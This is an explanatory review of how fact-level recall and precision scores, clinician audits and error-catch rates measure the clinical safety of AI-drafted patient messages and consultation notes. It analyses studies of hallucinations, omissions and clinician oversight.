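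A clinician therefore has to read the unsupported additions and grade each one for possible harm. Reporting the number in each grade is safer than combining them into a weighted precision, because harmless facts can dilute a weighted average. A reply with 39 supported facts and the advice to stop the blood thinner has an ordinary precision of 0.975. Even if the dangerous advice had ten times the weight of each other fact, weighted precision would be 39/49, or 0.80.

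## What the scores can and cannot show about clinical safety

Fact recall and fact precision count the differences between two texts. They are relevant to safety only if those differences include the errors that could hurt a patient. Luo and colleagues tested this by asking two urologists to look for such errors in edited replies, without showing them which facts the metric had flagged.

### The urologists' review

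The urologists looked for factual errors, fabrications and clinically problematic statements in the 163 replies that Llama had edited with the simple prompt. They objected to 32 of the replies, and their objections fell into six categories. Machine learning researchers then sorted the facts that the metric had flagged as lost or added in those replies into the same categories. They counted an error as detected if at least one flagged fact from the reply was in the category the urologists had given the error.

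| What the urologists objected to | Replies | Replies with a flagged fact of the same kind | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added follow-up recommendation | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| Clinical assumption or speculation | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Clinical inaccuracy | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Unnecessary advice | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Unnecessary doubt or fear | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| False reassurance | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 32 | 29 | 91% |

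With only 32 cases, the 95% interval for the overall coverage runs from about 76% to 97%. The figures support the claim that when the urologists disliked something in a reply, the metric had usually flagged a fact of the same kind. Luo and colleagues go further and conclude that the metric captures most clinically important errors, although many of its individual flags were wrong.

Luo and colleagues report no false alarm rate, so their results don't show that the metric can separate good replies from bad ones. The metric flagged 191 lost facts and 262 added ones, an average of 2.8 flags per reply. If the flags fell on replies at random, about 94% of the replies would have at least one. The urologists objected to 20% of all replies, and they would have objected to at most 21% of those with a flag, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from seeing one. Real flags probably cluster in some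 replies, which would make them a little more informative.

Requiring the categories to match makes coincidental agreement less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a third of all flagged facts concern follow-up, a reply with three flags has a 70% chance of containing at least one such fact, whatever the urologists thought of the reply. The researchers sorted the flagged facts only for the replies that the urologists had objected to, so nobody knows how often the other 131 replies contained flagged facts of the same kinds. The researchers also weren't clinicians, and the paper doesn't say whether they knew the urologists' verdict on each reply when they sorted its facts.

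A match doesn't guarantee that the urologists and the metric found the same error. If a urologist objected to an invented recommendation for a scan and the metric flagged only an invitation to call the office, the two would still match because both count as follow-up.

Nobody graded how serious the 32 errors were, and many seem mild. Luo and colleagues object to the extra follow-up recommendations because they may cause needless visits and anxiety. They give the cushioned bicycle seat as an example of unnecessary advice. The 11 assumptions and inaccuracies are closer to what most people would call a safety problem. The metric matched ten of them and missed one inaccuracy.

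The urologists' six categories all concern what the edited reply contains. None covers omissions, although the audit of the metric's flags had confirmed 139 lost facts in the same replies. The omissions may have been trivial, or the urologists may not have noticed them while searching for fabrications. Either way, the review provides no evidence on whether low fact recall predicts harm.

The scores detect false reassurance poorly because the splitter is instructed to skip emotional support. An evaluator has to check for false reassurance separately.

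A more convincing test would have clinicians read a random sample of replies and mark the exact words responsible for any harmful omission or addition. Another clinician, without knowing which replies had drawn objections, would then decide whether any fact the metric flagged described the same problem. This would show what share of harmful errors the metric finds and what share of harmless replies it flags.

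### From a high score to a safe reply

Suppose a system has a fact recall and a fact precision of 0.95. An evaluator who concludes from this that its replies are safe to send is assuming that:

1. the clinicians' responses are correct and tell the patients what they need to know
2. the splitter and the judge model find the facts that differ
3. the differences are harmless
4. no single reply is much worse than the average
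5. if a dangerous error does occur, a clinician corrects it before the patient acts on it

The first assumption fails when the reference contains an error or is out of date. For example, if a blood test comes back after the surgeon has written a reply, a faithful edit may repeat advice the surgeon would no longer give.

The second assumption is never quite true because splitters and judge models make errors. The third is the weakest because both scores give every difference the same weight.

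The fourth assumption can fail even when the average is high. Reading every reply in a test set may not show whether it holds, because dangerous errors can be rare. If clinicians find none in 163 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 18 in 1,000 (a one-sided 95% limit). To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, they would have to read about 3,000 replies without finding a dangerous error.

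The third and fifth assumptions are about harm and human oversight, which researchers can measure directly.

### How often errors are serious

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check notes of mock consultations, nearly all written by GPT-4. The 450 notes came from 18 set-ups, each used on 25 consultations. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

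| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctors counted | Note sentences that the transcript doesn't support | Relevant transcript sentences missing from the note |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 | 49,590 |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

In the notes Asgari and colleagues studied, major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, as they emphasise, but there were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. A hospital that tracked only fact precision would miss most of the serious errors in notes like these.

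The two error rates also look reassuringly low, even though the notes averaged 0.8 major errors each. One reason is that the 3.45% omission rate is a share of all 49,590 transcript sentences, relevant or not, so the share of relevant content omitted must be higher.

The type of hallucination also matters. The doctors classed 30% of hallucinations as negations, which are denials of something clinically relevant. These contradicted what the doctor and patient had said, and they appeared mostly in the plan, the part of a note that sets out next steps for colleagues and patients.

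These averages cover 18 set-ups, including failed experiments and one in which clinicians wrote the notes, so they don't describe any one product. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which develops software for writing such notes.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) summarises several audits of AI-written notes that also found omissions were the most common error. Biro and colleagues (2025) had doctors in training read scripted consultations to two commercial products, and omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues (2025) found that omissions made up 76% of errors across five products, and Kernberg and colleagues (2024) found 86% in notes written by ChatGPT.

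In their own audit of 565 notes from three products, however, Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up only 23% of the errors. They explain that an error count depends heavily on what the reviewers accept as an error. Language models reviewed each suspected error, with instructions to reject it if they reasonably could. The reviewers confirmed 9.3% of a sample of 1,295 suspected errors under these strict instructions, while the same model confirmed 79.0% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed error.

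The studies agree more closely when they count notes with errors instead of individual errors. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), physicians who used an AI scribe in their own clinics reported an omission in 18% of the notes they evaluated. They also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it, which fact recall does not measure. But 31 physicians evaluated only 356 of their 7,545 notes, and the results could be misleading if those notes weren't typical.

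Some of the additions in the three-product audit were clearly dangerous. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said that an examination wasn't possible, but the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash, which another doctor would read as something a colleague had seen.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) lists 59 types of error, developed from real drafts of replies to patients at Stanford. A physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers took half of the 100 from drafts that an automatic check had flagged, and that check flagged only about a fifth of all drafts. Most of the errors concerned clinical reasoning, which includes recommendations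 that don't fit how the clinic works. The list also includes faults such as a lack of empathy or a message that is too short, and the physician didn't rate how much harm each error could cause.

Clinicians' judgments are also an imperfect standard. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate three AI drafts for each of 51 messages. Average agreement between pairs of clinicians (weighted kappa) was 0.58 on completeness but only 0.25 on correctness. The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study agreed far better on correctness, but they were rating single sentences. Rating the correctness of a whole reply on a five-point scale also requires deciding how much each flaw matters. Luo and colleagues don't report how often their two urologists agreed, so a different pair might have objected to different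 replies.

### How many errors clinicians catch

A clinician usually reviews a draft before it reaches the patient, so the number of errors in drafts is only part of the risk:

Serious errors that reach patients = serious errors in the drafts × (1 − the share that clinicians catch)

In the 2025 study mentioned earlier, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. Other studies that Fox and colleagues cite found higher rates on different tasks. Clinicians who had the source document next to the text found 50% of omissions. Twelve radiologists caught an average of 62% of the words missing from reports, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to notice because they often leave the sentence looking incomplete.

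If 1,000 drafts contain 100 serious errors and physicians catch a third of them, 67 errors reach patients. If a better model reduces the errors to 75, but physicians come to trust the drafts and catch only a tenth, 68 reach patients. The drop to a tenth is hypothetical, but if it happened, fact recall and fact precision would rise even though patients were no safer.

Clinicians also differ in how much they correct. *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026) surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI to write notes. 41% said they corrected nearly all of the notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Those who corrected few may have had better notes or may have checked less carefully, and a survey can't show which. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but they could only rate the errors they had noticed, so this isn't strong evidence that the unnoticed errors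 were harmless.

Drafted messages to patients may help or harm them less than one would expect from the drafts' scores. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. An evaluation of the drafts alone therefore covers text that patients rarely receive unchanged.

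Cao and colleagues asked clinicians how much editing each draft needed. The clinicians judged that about 70% of drafts from two systems that searched the hospital's records needed none, compared with 28% of drafts from the tool built into the hospital's software. The researchers warn that clinicians may still have to verify the details in a draft that needs no editing. They didn't measure editing time or patient outcomes, and they state that their study doesn't establish clinical safety. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' study overlooked many planted errors, so a clinician's judgment that a draft needs no editing is weak evidence that it contains no errors.

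### Where fact-level scores help

A fact-level check is most useful for its list of missing facts. Fox and colleagues tested this on 87 of the AI-written notes in which their audit had confirmed an omission. Their rule from the earlier test, which flags a note if it lacks a critical fact from the transcript, flagged 45 of the 87. In 34 of those, it identified the omission that the audit had confirmed, though this count is approximate because the researchers matched the descriptions by shared words. A reviewer could go straight to the missing fact in most of the flagged notes.

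The same rule flagged 39 of 174 notes (22%) in which the audit had found no errors, compared with 2.7% of the artificial test notes described earlier. Some of these flags may point to real omissions that the audit missed, but a hospital should measure the false alarm rate on its own texts before it relies on such a rule.

When a model edits a physician's reply, the reference exists before the message goes out, so the software could show the physician every lost and added fact next to the edited text. This would mean 2.8 flags per reply for Llama's edits, which busy physicians might start to ignore, and 1.2 for Gemini's. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether such a display helps physicians catch more errors, but a study with planted errors could.

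When a model drafts the first reply to a message, there is no clinician's response to compare it with. Fact recall and precision can therefore show how a system performed on past drafts, but they can't be used to screen a new one. Chen and colleagues instead gave a judge model up to five earlier replies by clinicians to similar messages. With these replies, the judge model found 59 of the 102 specific errors that a physician had identified, compared with 30 without them, but it also raised 75 false alarms.

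The scores are also useful for comparing versions of one system on the same task. Asgari and colleagues made such comparisons using doctors' counts of errors instead of automatic scores. In one experiment, they had GPT-4 list the facts in the transcript before it wrote the note. Compared with an earlier prompt on the same 25 consultations, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. An automatic fact-level check would probably have detected a change that large within minutes, before any doctor read the notes.

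After another change of prompt, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, which Asgari and colleagues report as a 75% reduction. With so few errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Scores from different versions of a system are comparable only if the measuring method stays the same. Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewers' instructions and got more than eight times as many confirmed errors. A developer should keep the references, prompts, splitter and judge model fixed. If the judge model has to change, the developer can rescore the old version's replies with the new judge to avoid mistaking a stricter judge for a worse system.

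A drop in either score is a good reason to hold back a new version until someone has read the facts that newly failed. A stable score is weaker evidence that the version is safe to release, because a dangerous error can replace a trivial one without changing the score.

### What else a safety evaluation needs

Clinicians have to rate the possible harm of the facts that failed. They should also read a random sample of replies in which nothing failed, since these can contain errors the metric can't detect. At least two clinicians should rate each reply independently, because Cao and colleagues' raters had low agreement on correctness.

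Asgari and colleagues combine the severity of an error with its likelihood, as makers of medical devices do. Severity ranges from a minor upset to the death of several patients. Likelihood is rated very low if the error occurs in fewer than 1% of notes. Using this scale requires far more notes than the 25 in each experiment, because even if an error never appears in 25 notes, its true rate could be as high as 11%. A clinic should also convert rates into numbers of patients. At a clinic that sends 10,000 replies a month, an error in 0.5% of them would affect 50 patients a month.

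Someone also has to check the replies against the patient's record, including the dates of the supporting notes, or against medical literature when the question is general. Neither score can replace this check.

Finally, researchers have to study the system in use. They can plant known errors in a test version of the inbox and count how many of the errors clinicians catch, then repeat the test months later to see whether clinicians have become less attentive. They should also compare the messages clinicians send with the patients' records, and ask patients what they understood and what they did.
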